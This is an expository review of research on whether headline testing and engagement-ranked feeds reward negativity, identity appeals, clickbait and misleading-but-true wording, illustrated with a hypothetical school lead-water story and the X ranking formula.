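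Withholding can also fail because people don't always want the answer. Banerjee and Urminsky cite research showing that an information gap motivates people only if they don't expect the answer to be unpleasant. Carnegie Mellon University describes later experiments in which Russell Golman and colleagues confirmed that people's desire for information depends on how important it feels (even if it has no practical use), how much attention they are paying to the question, and whether the news is likely to be good or bad. A parent who dreads the answer may scroll past a headline about lead in the water. This might be one reason why fear words did badly at Upworthy, although no one has tested that explanation on the archive.

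People may also find vague headlines less credible. The Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines* describes an experiment on political news that compared traditional headlines, which give the main idea, with forward-reference headlines and questions, which leave more uncertain. The researchers separately measured people's reactions to the headline, their expectations of the article and their intention to engage with it. Measuring these separately is useful because a reader may find a headline irritating, expect a poor article and still click to get the answer, which a headline test would record as a success.

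### Simple wording

In research covering more than 30,000 headline tests, simple wording won more clicks than complex wording. One Man and His Blog's *The secret to a great headline revealed* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that typical news readers, unlike journalists, preferred simple headlines. This is a good argument for testing, because journalists read so much news that they may be poor judges of what other people find clear, and click data can help correct their judgment.

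Simpler headlines did not get more clicks in every analysis. Gligorić and colleagues found no significant relationship between reading ease and success at Upworthy. Robertson and colleagues found that complex headlines did slightly worse in their main model, but not reliably in the more flexible one. In the data from the 398 platforms, headlines that were easier to read did slightly better. Longer headlines got more clicks in both Upworthy studies, so any advantage of simple headlines doesn't come from their being short.

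Simple wording is hard to call exploitation, because a parent who understands a headline at once can better decide whether to read the story. One could object that people tend to think better of a message when it is easy to process, whatever its merits, and Banerjee and Urminsky review evidence for this. A writer could also simplify the water story to "Lead found in school water", which drops the 37 schools that passed. But any mistaken belief would then come from leaving out the number, and a writer can include it and still use simple words.

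### What people report they would do

In surveys, people often react badly to the techniques that are supposed to win clicks. In Vijaykumar's *The clickbait paradox* (2026), 203 adults rated mock social media posts that were either true or false, and written either as clickbait or in a plainer style. They reported how likely they were to like, comment on or share each post, and how truthful and credible it seemed. Participants said they were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, and they were least likely to engage with clickbait.

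Clickbait style also made posts seem less truthful and less credible. The drop was larger for accurate posts than for false ones, which is the paradox in the title. This may be partly because people already gave false posts low ratings, which left less room for those ratings to fall.

The participants who became less willing to engage were mainly those who knew more about how news media work. Those who knew less were more likely to find clickbait credible. If clickbait does exploit readers, those who don't recognise it are probably the most exposed, and an average over all participants can hide this.

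A much larger experiment, reported in Nohlen (2026), *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, found a similar asymmetry. In it, 5,121 people in five European countries read true and false statements about climate change, some of which used persuasion techniques such as loaded language or name-calling. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mainly with the true statements. But appeals to authority and false either-or choices increased agreement with false claims relative to true ones.

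Publishers' tests can favour these techniques even if people dislike them, partly because surveys and click counts measure different groups. A survey averages everyone's answers, while a click-through rate depends on the small minority who click. Suppose a plain headline gets 14 clicks from 1,000 readers and a clickbait version gets 18. The clickbait version wins by 29%, even if it annoyed 900 of the people who saw it. A survey of the same 1,000 readers would probably find that they preferred the plain one.

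People also read headlines differently in a survey than on a homepage. In a survey, they consider each headline deliberately and know a researcher will see their answers, so they may describe the reader they would like to be. On a homepage, they glance at dozens of headlines and click in private, often on impulse. Mock posts also have no article behind them, so clicking can't satisfy participants' curiosity. Liking, commenting and sharing, the actions in Vijaykumar's experiment, are public on most platforms, and someone might click on a post they would be embarrassed to share.

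The same doubts apply to the experiments in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, where participants rated how likely they were to read a story. The paper's field data show that negative wording does not generally win more real clicks. But its explanation, that readers who seek credibility suspect manipulation, relies on what people reported.

### Bias or reasonable interest?

A preference for negative news is not necessarily a mistake. Bad news often calls for action, while good news usually doesn't. A parent who learns that the water at their child's school is unsafe, for example, needs to tell the child to stop drinking it. Robertson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people attend to negative information from infancy, and that this helps them plan for and avoid threats. They also note that their data don't show what readers felt. A generally useful habit can still mislead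 people in particular cases, and the question is whether it did so here.

To test whether the negative headline, "Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools", wins clicks by making readers overestimate the danger, a researcher could ask them how many of the city's schools they think have a problem. If they answer roughly correctly and still want to read the story, their interest looks reasonable. If they greatly overestimate the danger and lose interest on hearing that 37 of the 40 schools passed, the headline was winning clicks through that misjudgement. Neither the Upworthy archive nor the data from the 398 platforms can settle this, because neither records what readers believed.

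That test would not work for a headline that withholds the result, because anyone who clicked to learn the result will lose interest once they know it, whether or not the click was sensible. The test should instead be whether the answer was worth their time. It probably was for a parent with a child at one of the 40 schools, but not for someone in another city who clicked only because not knowing the result bothered them, and who left after five seconds feeling cheated.

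Withheld facts may harm people who never click more than those who do. In *The Attention–Information Tradeoff*, Serra-Garcia (2025) gave freelance writers different incentives to attract attention when summarising scientific findings. According to UC San Diego's *Missing Information Can Misinform*, they wrote nearly 600 summaries, which the study then used in experiments with more than 3,700 participants. Writers with an incentive to attract attention left out more information, but their summaries were no less accurate. These summaries made more people want to read further, and those who read further ended up knowing more. Most people did not want to, and they ended up knowing less and holding more biased beliefs than they would have after a fuller summary.

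## Does appealing to group identity win attention?

Psychologists call the people a reader counts as "us" the in-group and those the reader counts as "them" the out-group. A headline writer can refer to either group by naming a party, religion, race or neighbourhood, as in the headline addressed to East Siders.

Appeals to group identity might win attention by making news seem relevant. In *The Rise of and Demand for Identity-Oriented Media Coverage* (2023), a Hoover Institution talk, the political scientist Daniel Hopkins argued that people use their social identities to filter news because there is far more of it than anyone can read. *Perceived self and social relevance of content motivates news sharing* (Cosme, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 2,559 participants, which found that people were more willing to share a climate or health story if they thought it mattered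 to them or to people they knew. Writing a comment about why the story mattered made them more willing still, but merely thinking about why it mattered, while lying in a brain scanner, did not.

Another possible reason is that bad news about a group puts its members on guard. Hopkins's team wanted to label posts that contained a threat to a group's identity, but could not do so reliably.

People may also share stories to show loyalty to their group. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports that when partisans shared messages with moral and emotional language, other people saw them as more committed to their own side but less open-minded. This motive can explain why people share a story, but not why they click on one in private.

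### "Us" and "them" in headline tests

The best evidence on clicks comes from the Upworthy archive. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 headlines with 164 million impressions. The relative lift was 4.3% for headlines with negative language alone, 5.9% for those with identity language alone, and 9.9% for those with both.

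"Additive" means that each ingredient adds about the same lift whether or not the other is present. The table applies these lifts to the school-water story, starting from Upworthy's average click-through rate of 1.5%. The lifts are averages over thousands of headlines, so the counts only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Headline | Language | Clicks per 100,000 impressions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead above legal limit at 3 of 40 city schools, inspectors find | Neither | 1,500 |
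| Toxic lead contaminates water at three city schools | Negative | 1,565 |
| East Siders, the three schools with lead in the water are all ours | Identity | 1,589 |
| East Siders, toxic lead contaminates the water at three of our schools | Both | 1,649 |

The gains from using the negative words and the group appeal separately add up to about 153 clicks. The last headline, which uses both, gains about 149, so the two don't reinforce each other.

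The effect of negative words depends heavily on which group they describe. Rasmussen and colleagues found that negativity about out-groups raised engagement by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for in-groups. For a reader on the East Side, "West Side officials ignored lead in our schools" attacks an out-group, and "East Side principals ignored lead in our schools" attacks the in-group. The inspectors found neither, so a writer who followed this result would have to look for somebody to blame. If all these percentages have the same baseline, 14.1% is more than the sum of the two separate lifts, which suggests that the additive pattern holds for the average headline but not for attacks on out-groups.

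In *The rise of and demand for identity-oriented media coverage*, Hopkins, Lelkes and Wolken (2025) used the same archive and got a similar figure for identity language. They compared headlines for the same story across 3,828 Upworthy experiments, counting a headline as identity-oriented only if it referred explicitly to race or ethnicity, gender, religion or partisanship. They labelled some headlines by hand and used BERT, a language model, to label more. In the 2023 talk, Hopkins said identity language added just under 0.8 clicks per 1,000 impressions, about 5% of Upworthy's average rate. The word "Obama" added about as many. The published paper reports firm evidence only for racial and ethnic cues, and suggestive evidence for the other identities. "East Siders" would not have counted as identity language, so any estimate for a neighbourhood appeal is a guess.

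As with negative words, editors chose the wording, so an identity cue often came with other changes. In one pair from Hopkins's talk, both headlines promoted a story about insults, but only the one with the identity cue revealed who had been insulted. The archive also has no data on individual readers, so a researcher who labels a group as "out" has to assume something about who was reading.

Addressing readers as "us" does not seem to be enough to win attention. Gligorić and colleagues found that Upworthy headlines were less likely to win if they contained words such as "we" and "our". Their estimate implies that such a headline would beat an otherwise similar one about 46 times in 100, compared with 52 times for a headline with "they" or "them". But "we" and "our" often don't refer to a social group, as in "our planet", so this is weak evidence against appeals to a named in-group.

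### Public sharing

Before the headline tests, most of the evidence came from social media posts. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. They counted names of politicians and words such as "leftist" or "conservative", and classed each as in-group or out-group according to the account's politics. Each out-group word raised the odds of a share by 67% overall, by 41% for news outlets and by 99% for members of Congress. In-group words had no significant effect on average. Out-group words also drew more "angry" reactions, and in-group words drew more "love" reactions.

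Rathje and colleagues link this to affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing political side beyond disagreement with its policies. People who define their own side mainly by its opposition to the other can show loyalty by sharing attacks. But the results are correlational, and a mention of the out-group is not necessarily an attack. One of the most shared posts from liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached, which counts as out-group language but was also major news.

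The 67% from the study of posts and the 5.9% from headline tests don't show that identity matters ten times as much in public, because only the headline tests held the story constant. Hopkins's Facebook data allow a better comparison because they cover shares and clicks for the same links. Some identity content gained shares but not clicks. Hopkins tentatively suggests that people can tell from the blurb whether a story is good or bad for their side, so they don't need to open it.

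Negativity and group identity may also combine differently for shares than for clicks. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that negative articles mainly about out-group politicians gained more shares than the two factors would produce separately. If so, a newsroom that optimised for shares would have more to gain from attacking the other side than one that optimised for clicks, although this study too compared different stories.

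Identity affects what people read even in private. *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which partisans changed how much news they read, and what kind, depending on whether the day's headlines were good or bad for their party.

### Moral words and the letters X, Y and Z

The study of out-group words built on earlier work about words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found that each such word in a tweet about gun control, same-sex marriage or climate change was associated with about 20% more retweets. This pattern became known as moral contagion.

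Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, #MeToo and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted wider sharing in only two of them. In the other four they made no significant difference or predicted less sharing. As a deliberately absurd test, the researchers also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared. The letters predicted wider sharing in four of the six sets, and in five of the six they were a better predictor than moral-emotional words alone. Because these letters have no plausible effect on sharing, the test showed that such large and messy datasets contain many meaningless correlations that the usual statistical checks don't catch.

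In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the original study in a preregistered analysis of 849,266 messages and found that sharing increased by 15% per moral-emotional word. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12%, with a likely range of 6% to 19%. The correlation therefore holds on average, but is smaller than first estimated. Pooling can't show that the words cause the sharing, because people may use moral language mostly about bigger events, which would bias every dataset in the same way. Experiments give better evidence of causation. Brady and Van Bavel ran five, with 2,498 participants, and found that adding moral-emotional expressions to political messages made people more willing to share them. Briefly reminding participants of their political identity had less consistent effects.

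The size of the effect remains uncertain. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the nine datasets from the 2017 and 2021 papers, using a language model instead of a word list to identify moral language. Moral language predicted wider sharing in seven of the nine. For #MeToo tweets, the estimate changed from 9% less sharing with the word list to 92% more with the language model, so the result depends heavily on how moral language is identified. The effect also varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that moral-emotional language in Chinese social media posts spread widely when the blame fell on individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed when the issue was governance.

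### Audience or algorithm?

If people engage with news that suits their own side, the news that does best should vary with the audience. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) tested this using all the posts with news links, more than 10 million, from January 2024 on X, BlueSky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. It compared each user's posts only with that user's other posts, so differences in follower counts between users could not explain the results.

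Across all seven platforms combined, neither conservative nor liberal news had an advantage in likes and reshares. Each did better on platforms where most of the news shared its political leaning. The correlation between a platform's politics and the kind of news that did well there was 0.78, which is strong but rests on only seven platforms.

Links to lower-quality outlets, by contrast, did better everywhere. A user's posts linking to the lowest-quality sites got roughly 7% more engagement than their posts linking to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links did better even on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by engagement (Dolan, 2025, *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news*). On X, where view counts were available, the association between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the association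 between low quality and engagement, so extra exposure cannot explain all of the difference.

This is good evidence that an audience can produce these patterns without a ranking algorithm. Algorithms could still do harm, because a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement may amplify whatever its users already prefer, including hostility to out-groups. The study also covers only one month and leaves out Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. People choose their platforms, so a platform's politics depends partly on who has already left.

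### What a system can learn without knowing its readers

A headline test needs no information about anyone's identity to favour a group appeal. Suppose a share s of a site's readers live on the East Side. The East Siders headline raises their click-through rate by 20% and lowers everyone else's by 10%, and the two groups otherwise click equally often. The overall lift is

0.20s − 0.10(1 − s) = 0.30s − 0.10

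The headline gains 8% at a site where 60% of readers are East Siders and loses 2.5% at a site where 25% are. A bandit algorithm would therefore promote it at the first site and drop it at the second, without recording where readers live. The headline also wins at a site with 40% East Siders, even though it puts off most readers there, because East Siders react more strongly than the others.

The effect of attacking out-groups would be among the easier ones to detect in headline tests. At Upworthy's average click-through rate, a rule of thumb for test size gives about 53,000 impressions per headline to reliably detect the 14.1% lift from such attacks. That is about 15 typical Upworthy tests pooled together, if they all compare the same kind of wording. Detecting a 5.9% lift from identity language would take about 85 tests, and detecting the effect of one extra negative word would take about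 560.

Editors can learn the same lesson more informally from likes, and perhaps wrongly. Hopkins's team found that identity references became more common in tweets from 19 news outlets between 2008 and 2021. Events such as the murder of George Floyd explain some of the increase. The team also found that tweets with identity references got about 20% more likes. An editor who sees the extra likes may use more of these references, whether or not they caused the likes.

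Software can also use clicks to describe an audience. Jung and An gave a language model pairs of Upworthy headlines, with the winner marked, and had it describe the kind of reader whose clicks had produced those winners. This method can only describe a typical reader. To show East Siders one headline and West Siders another, a publisher would need information that distinguishes them, such as their location or past clicks. A rule about whom to attack also doesn't transfer well between sites, since one site's out-group may be another site's readers.

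## What do readers come to believe wrongly?

Psychologists study what readers believe by showing them a headline, a feed or an image and then questioning them, because researchers can't tell this from click records. They find that readers sometimes form false beliefs even when every word of the headline is true.

### False conclusions from true headlines

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, studied headlines that were accurate but stressed a minor point. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories. One story reported that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much further over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", and half saw "Number of Burglaries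 Going Up". Everyone read the same text, which contained both facts. In a quiz afterwards, students who had read headlines that matched the main point averaged 58%, and those who had read the misleading ones averaged 46%.

Ecker and colleagues offer two reasons. People read the headline first and interpret the article in light of it, and they then struggle to update their memory when the text suggests otherwise. With only 51 students, the 12-point gap is a rough estimate. For opinion pieces, the headline had no effect on memory, but it could still sway people's views, according to Big Think. In one article, major health organisations disagreed with an invented citizens' group, and readers' opinions differed depending on whether the headline was "Fears of Fluoride in Drinking Water" or "Fluoride Beneficial in Drinking Water".

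A second experiment, with 47 students, paired crime stories with a photograph of one person involved. When the headline focused on the criminal, students rated photographs of victims and prosecutors less favourably. A headline about lead might similarly damage the reputation of a blameless school principal pictured beside it.

Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues compared accurate, exaggerated and question headlines in a much larger pair of experiments, reported in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*. They separated people who read the article from people who saw only its headline. One story was about a treatment that had removed HIV from 30% of test mice. Its exaggerated headline, "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals", was literally true but left out the 30%.

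In the second experiment, 1,674 people answered three true-or-false questions on the facts of a story about HIV, air pollution or bitter tastes. Their average scores out of three, some of which follow from the differences that the paper reports, were roughly these:

| Headline | Saw only the headline | Read the whole article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Exaggerated | 1.1 | 1.9 |
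| Question | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Reading the article corrected most, but not all, of the misunderstanding caused by a bad headline. The result of the first experiment, with 629 people and a story headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer", was more worrying. People given the exaggerated headline scored no better on the facts after reading the whole article than people who saw only the headline. The second experiment did not reproduce this result.

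The researchers marked "I do not know" as wrong, so a low score does not always mean that a reader believed something false. Someone who sees only the headline "Did researchers just eliminate HIV from the genomes of living animals?" has not learned the answer but may not believe anything untrue. The headlines also had no detectable effect on how at risk people felt. Among people who read the article, the remaining gap in scores was only about 0.2 or 0.3 of a question, which may be why Munger and colleagues found no effect of clickbait on the information people retained.

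False conclusions that readers draw for themselves can be hard to correct. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment with a story about stolen jewellery. One version said that the owners' son might have taken it, while another mentioned only his recent gambling debts. Some readers then saw a correction explaining that he had been away on business. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) reports that the correction worked less well when the story had hinted at the son's guilt without stating it.

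Even irrelevant details can distort beliefs. Suppose a parent knows that 3 of the 40 schools have lead in their water and has no other information, so the chance that their child's school is affected is 7.5%. The parent then reads that inspectors arrived at 7 a.m. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

new odds = old odds × P(detail | lead) / P(detail | no lead)

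The inspectors would have arrived at that hour either way, so the fraction is 1 and the odds should stay the same. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) found that people given such uninformative details often revised their beliefs anyway, as if both possibilities were equally likely. They did so most often when the details appeared as clues in a story, and almost never when they were told outright in the story that there was no new information. The experiment did not use headlines, but it shows how a writer could mislead people without lying.

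### The school-water headline

An editor would probably veto "City schools are poisoning children with lead" but allow "Lead found in city schools' water", because it is literally true. The headline leaves out how many schools were affected, and a parent could easily assume most of them were. A parent who opens the article learns that 37 of the 40 schools passed and will probably correct most of the mistake.

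But at Upworthy's average click-through rate, only 1,500 of every 100,000 impressions lead someone to open the article. If each impression were a different person, and one in ten of the 98,500 who didn't click concluded from the headline that most schools had lead in their water, 9,850 people would be mistaken, more than six times as many as opened the article.

Some readers would also pass the headline on. In 2024 a team led by S. Shyam Sundar at Penn State reported on more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75% of the shares came from people who had not clicked the link first. People were more likely to share political links without clicking when the content suited their own politics. Fact-checkers had identified 2,969 of the links as leading to false content, and users shared these more than 41 million times without opening them.

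Fewer than three quarters of sharers may have known only the headline. NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* quotes Eugene Cho Snyder, one of the researchers, as noting that some people may have read the story by another route. Facebook had added random noise to the data to protect privacy, so the team analysed links with more than 2,395 shares, where the noise mattered less. Less popular links may follow a different pattern.

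### Familiar claims and other people's outrage

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled four decades of evidence, comprising 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants.

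The effect extends to headlines. Lin (2022), in *Medium of mass misinformation*, found that people gave higher truth ratings to both real and satirical headlines if they had seen them two days earlier. PsyPost describes research in which even people who supported climate science found climate-sceptical claims more truthful after repetition. People can still reject a claim they rate as more truthful, though, if they move only from "certainly false" to "probably false".

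Repetition also doesn't always make claims more believable. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect vanished for advertising claims when people concentrated on whether the claims were accurate, whether they saw little or a lot of advertising. Greater familiarity can even come with less belief. In *Effects of Associative Inference on Individuals’ Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2022), people were more likely to recognise a false story if other news items had suggested it, but they rated it as less accurate.

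Someone scrolling through a homepage is probably not concentrating on accuracy, and testing tools can make them see the same headline more often. Parse.ly's tool counts only a visitor's first impression, so if a parent saw "Lead found in city schools' water" on five visits without clicking, the test would record one impression and no click.

People may also misjudge the emotions of other social media users. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, define moral outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong. They used software to find tweets about US politics, then messaged the posters within 15 minutes and asked them to rate how outraged and how happy they had felt on a seven-point scale. Other people then read the tweets and guessed the posters' ratings.

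Readers overestimated writers' outrage by about 0.6 points in each of three studies, while their guesses about happiness were not significantly off. People who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate outrage more, although the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. The overestimates may arise partly because readers have only text to go on and may expect anger, and partly because writers may express more anger than they feel. The researchers could not fully separate these explanations. They also had to rely on what writers reported feeling, and some writers may have played down their anger when asked.

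Misjudging individuals can lead people to misjudge a whole group. Brady and colleagues built two mock Twitter feeds from tweets whose authors had reported similar levels of outrage. One feed used tweets whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated, and the other used tweets they had judged more accurately. People who saw the first feed rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for the second.

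Most of that gap exists because the researchers chose tweets for the first feed that readers had already judged to be angrier. Comparing the feed's rating with those earlier ratings better measures what the feed itself added. Readers had given the tweets in the angrier feed an average of 5.30 when they judged them one at a time, so seeing them together added about half a point. The calmer feed produced no significant increase. In another experiment, people who saw the angrier feed also believed that its users disliked the opposing political side much more, and they thought it more acceptable to post outraged messages there.

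Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found an error that had duplicated some observations in the three Twitter studies. All the reported effects remained after the correction. This rules out the error as the cause of the effects, but because the new analysis used the same data, it doesn't show that a new experiment would reproduce them.

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found a related mistake about how common bad behaviour is. The 1,090 people they surveyed in three studies substantially overestimated the number of users who post harmful content. A small group of very active users produces most of it. PsyPost points out that the research covered only Americans and two kinds of harmful behaviour on two platforms.

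If a headline such as "East Side parents furious over lead in school water" were based on a dozen angry posts, it could mislead people about a group in the same way. Brady and colleagues tested tweets rather than headlines, so the size of any such effect for headlines is unknown.

### Image changes too slight to notice

Publishers test pictures as well as words, which raises the question of whether an image could influence people through details they don't notice. The most relevant evidence comes from research on image classifiers, programs that estimate how likely an image is to show a cat, a truck or something else. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To make one, researchers calculate how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's estimates, and then adjust all the pixels together to raise its estimate for, say,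 "cat". They limit the change by requiring that

|new value − old value| ≤ ε

for every pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. With ε = 2, a person can barely tell the new image from the original.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Participants typically felt that their choice was arbitrary, according to Elsayed and Mozer (2024) in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*.

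At the smallest change, ε = 2, people chose the version that matched the alteration 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier that had played no part in creating the images did so 85.3% of the time. To see how small the human effect is, suppose that the alteration decided a share q of the answers and people guessed the rest. Then

q + (1 − q)/2 = 0.52

and q is 4%. For the classifier, q would be about 71%. Larger changes had larger effects on people. Over all four strengths, from ε = 2 to ε = 16, they chose the matching version about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

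An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people and classifiers agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and the answers on offer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using two versions of the same picture, so that people couldn't choose by an obvious clue such as colour. They also reversed the question for the same pair, which showed that people were responding to the category and not just picking the less distorted image.

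The result does not show that tested thumbnails influence people below the level of awareness. The participants had to compare two nearly identical pictures and answer a question about them, whereas a reader on a homepage usually sees one version, surrounded by other stories, and can ignore it. Choosing the more cat-like picture of an omelette is very different from wanting to open a news story. People made few mistakes when asked directly what a picture showed, even when the changes to it were much stronger.

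An ordinary test is also unlikely to find such an image. The researchers computed each alteration from the inner workings of classifiers, whereas an editor supplies a few photographs that differ in visible ways, such as whether they show a child's face or a water tap. If one photograph gets more clicks, the visible difference is much more likely to be the reason than an invisible one. Even if an invisible alteration raised clicks by 4%, a test at Upworthy's average click-through rate would need about 660,000 impressions per version to detect the effect reliably.

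Veerabadran and colleagues think the finding is a reason for concern, because software could slightly influence very large numbers of people. An alteration can make an image look slightly more like a cat, but they leave open whether one could make a politician look more trustworthy.

### Which mistakes win a test

A headline test can reward a mistake only if it changes whether people click. Suppose a headline misleads a share m of its readers. If misled readers click at rate c₁ and everyone else at rate c₀, the overall click-through rate is

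(1 − m)c₀ + mc₁

A headline that gives readers a false belief can win or lose a test, depending on whether the belief makes them more or less likely to click. Suppose "Lead found in city schools' water" misleads 30% of readers, and the others click at a rate of 1.5%, as they would on a headline that misleads nobody. If the misled readers are alarmed and click at 2%, the overall rate rises to 1.65%, a relative lift of 10%. If they instead think they already know the story and click at only 1.2%, the overall rate falls to 1.41%.

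Misleading headlines may be more alarming than others. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public debate, rated 58.3% of messages that used a misleading technique as highly emotionally arousing, compared with 12.7% of the others. If a site's readers click on arousing headlines, a headline test there might therefore favour misleading ones. But fear words reduced clicks at Upworthy, and negative wording made no difference on average across 398 news sites, so we can't assume this happens at every site.

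A headline test counts clicks, so it doesn't detect mistakes that readers form after clicking. A reader who opens the burglary story counts as one click, whether or not they later remember the trend correctly. The test also doesn't show whether a claim seems truer on the fifth viewing, or whether readers overestimate how angry other parents are, unless this affects whether they click.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who see a headline and scroll past. To learn how often optimised headlines mislead them, a researcher would need to question them soon afterwards, using separate random samples for the winning and losing versions.

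## What does a feed amplify when it ranks by predicted engagement?

A headline test chooses between several wordings of one story, while a social media feed chooses among posts on different subjects by different people, separately for each user. Most large platforms order posts by how much engagement they expect each one to get, which is called engagement-based ranking. The wording of a post can therefore affect how many people see it, as well as how many of them click.

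Researchers usually measure what engagement ranking amplifies by comparing the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. If 30% of posts in the ranked feed are angry, compared with 20% in the chronological feed, the ranking amplifies anger.

### How a post gets its score

The best-documented example is X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and has updated it since. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, trace how the software assembles the "For You" feed. It first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts X's models predict might interest them. It then removes posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that X has flagged as unsafe. For each remaining post, a statistical model estimates the probability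 that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software combines these estimates into one score, sorts the posts by score and mixes in advertisements.

The score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight that X gives to that reaction. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports 2023 weights of 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. When X released its recommender again in January 2026, it had a new prediction model but still used a weighted sum. The weights X published in August 2026 reduced the weight of a reply to 5.0.

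Suppose two posts about the school water could appear at the top of one parent's feed. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column assumes that a like still counts for 0.5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights | Score if a reply counts for 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead above legal limit at 3 of 40 city schools, inspectors find | 5% | 0.2% | 0.025 + 0.027 = 0.052 | 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035 |
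| West Side officials ignored lead in our schools | 2% | 2% | 0.010 + 0.270 = 0.280 | 0.010 + 0.100 = 0.110 |

The calm post would get more reactions in total, about 52 for every 1,000 people like this parent, compared with 40 for the angry one. But the angry post scores more than five times as high under the 2023 weights and about three times as high with the lower reply weight. The calm post would score higher only if the reply weight were below about 0.83.

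A post that scores five times as high won't necessarily get five times as many readers, because reach depends on a complicated feedback loop between users and the algorithm, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* He also points out that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet". If the software expected the parent to give such feedback, the angry post could lose its lead.

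### What does a reply mean?

What a feed amplifies therefore depends largely on why people reply. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful, because they take effort to write, and likes and retweets as quick reactions. They compared tweets about the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility sites. In a weighted sum, enough expected likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies, and Li and Gao argue that this helps misinformation spread. In their simulation of the 2023 algorithm, changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility tweets, and sometimes increased it.

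But people can put effort into a reply because they are angry. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts the users followed. The values in those posts correlated moderately with the users' own (0.30 on average), but the values that the algorithm promoted from among the same posts had a slightly negative correlation with them (−0.15).

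Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, while posts they replied to fitted much less. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative. This suggests that some people reply to argue with a post, and that a feed that weights replies heavily then shows them more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this explanation causally. Their data on individual reactions are also limited. They recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, or about 65, were replies.

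These two accounts of replies can both be true. Weighting replies heavily could hold back some misinformation, which tends to draw a smaller share of replies, while still promoting attacks that people feel they have to answer.

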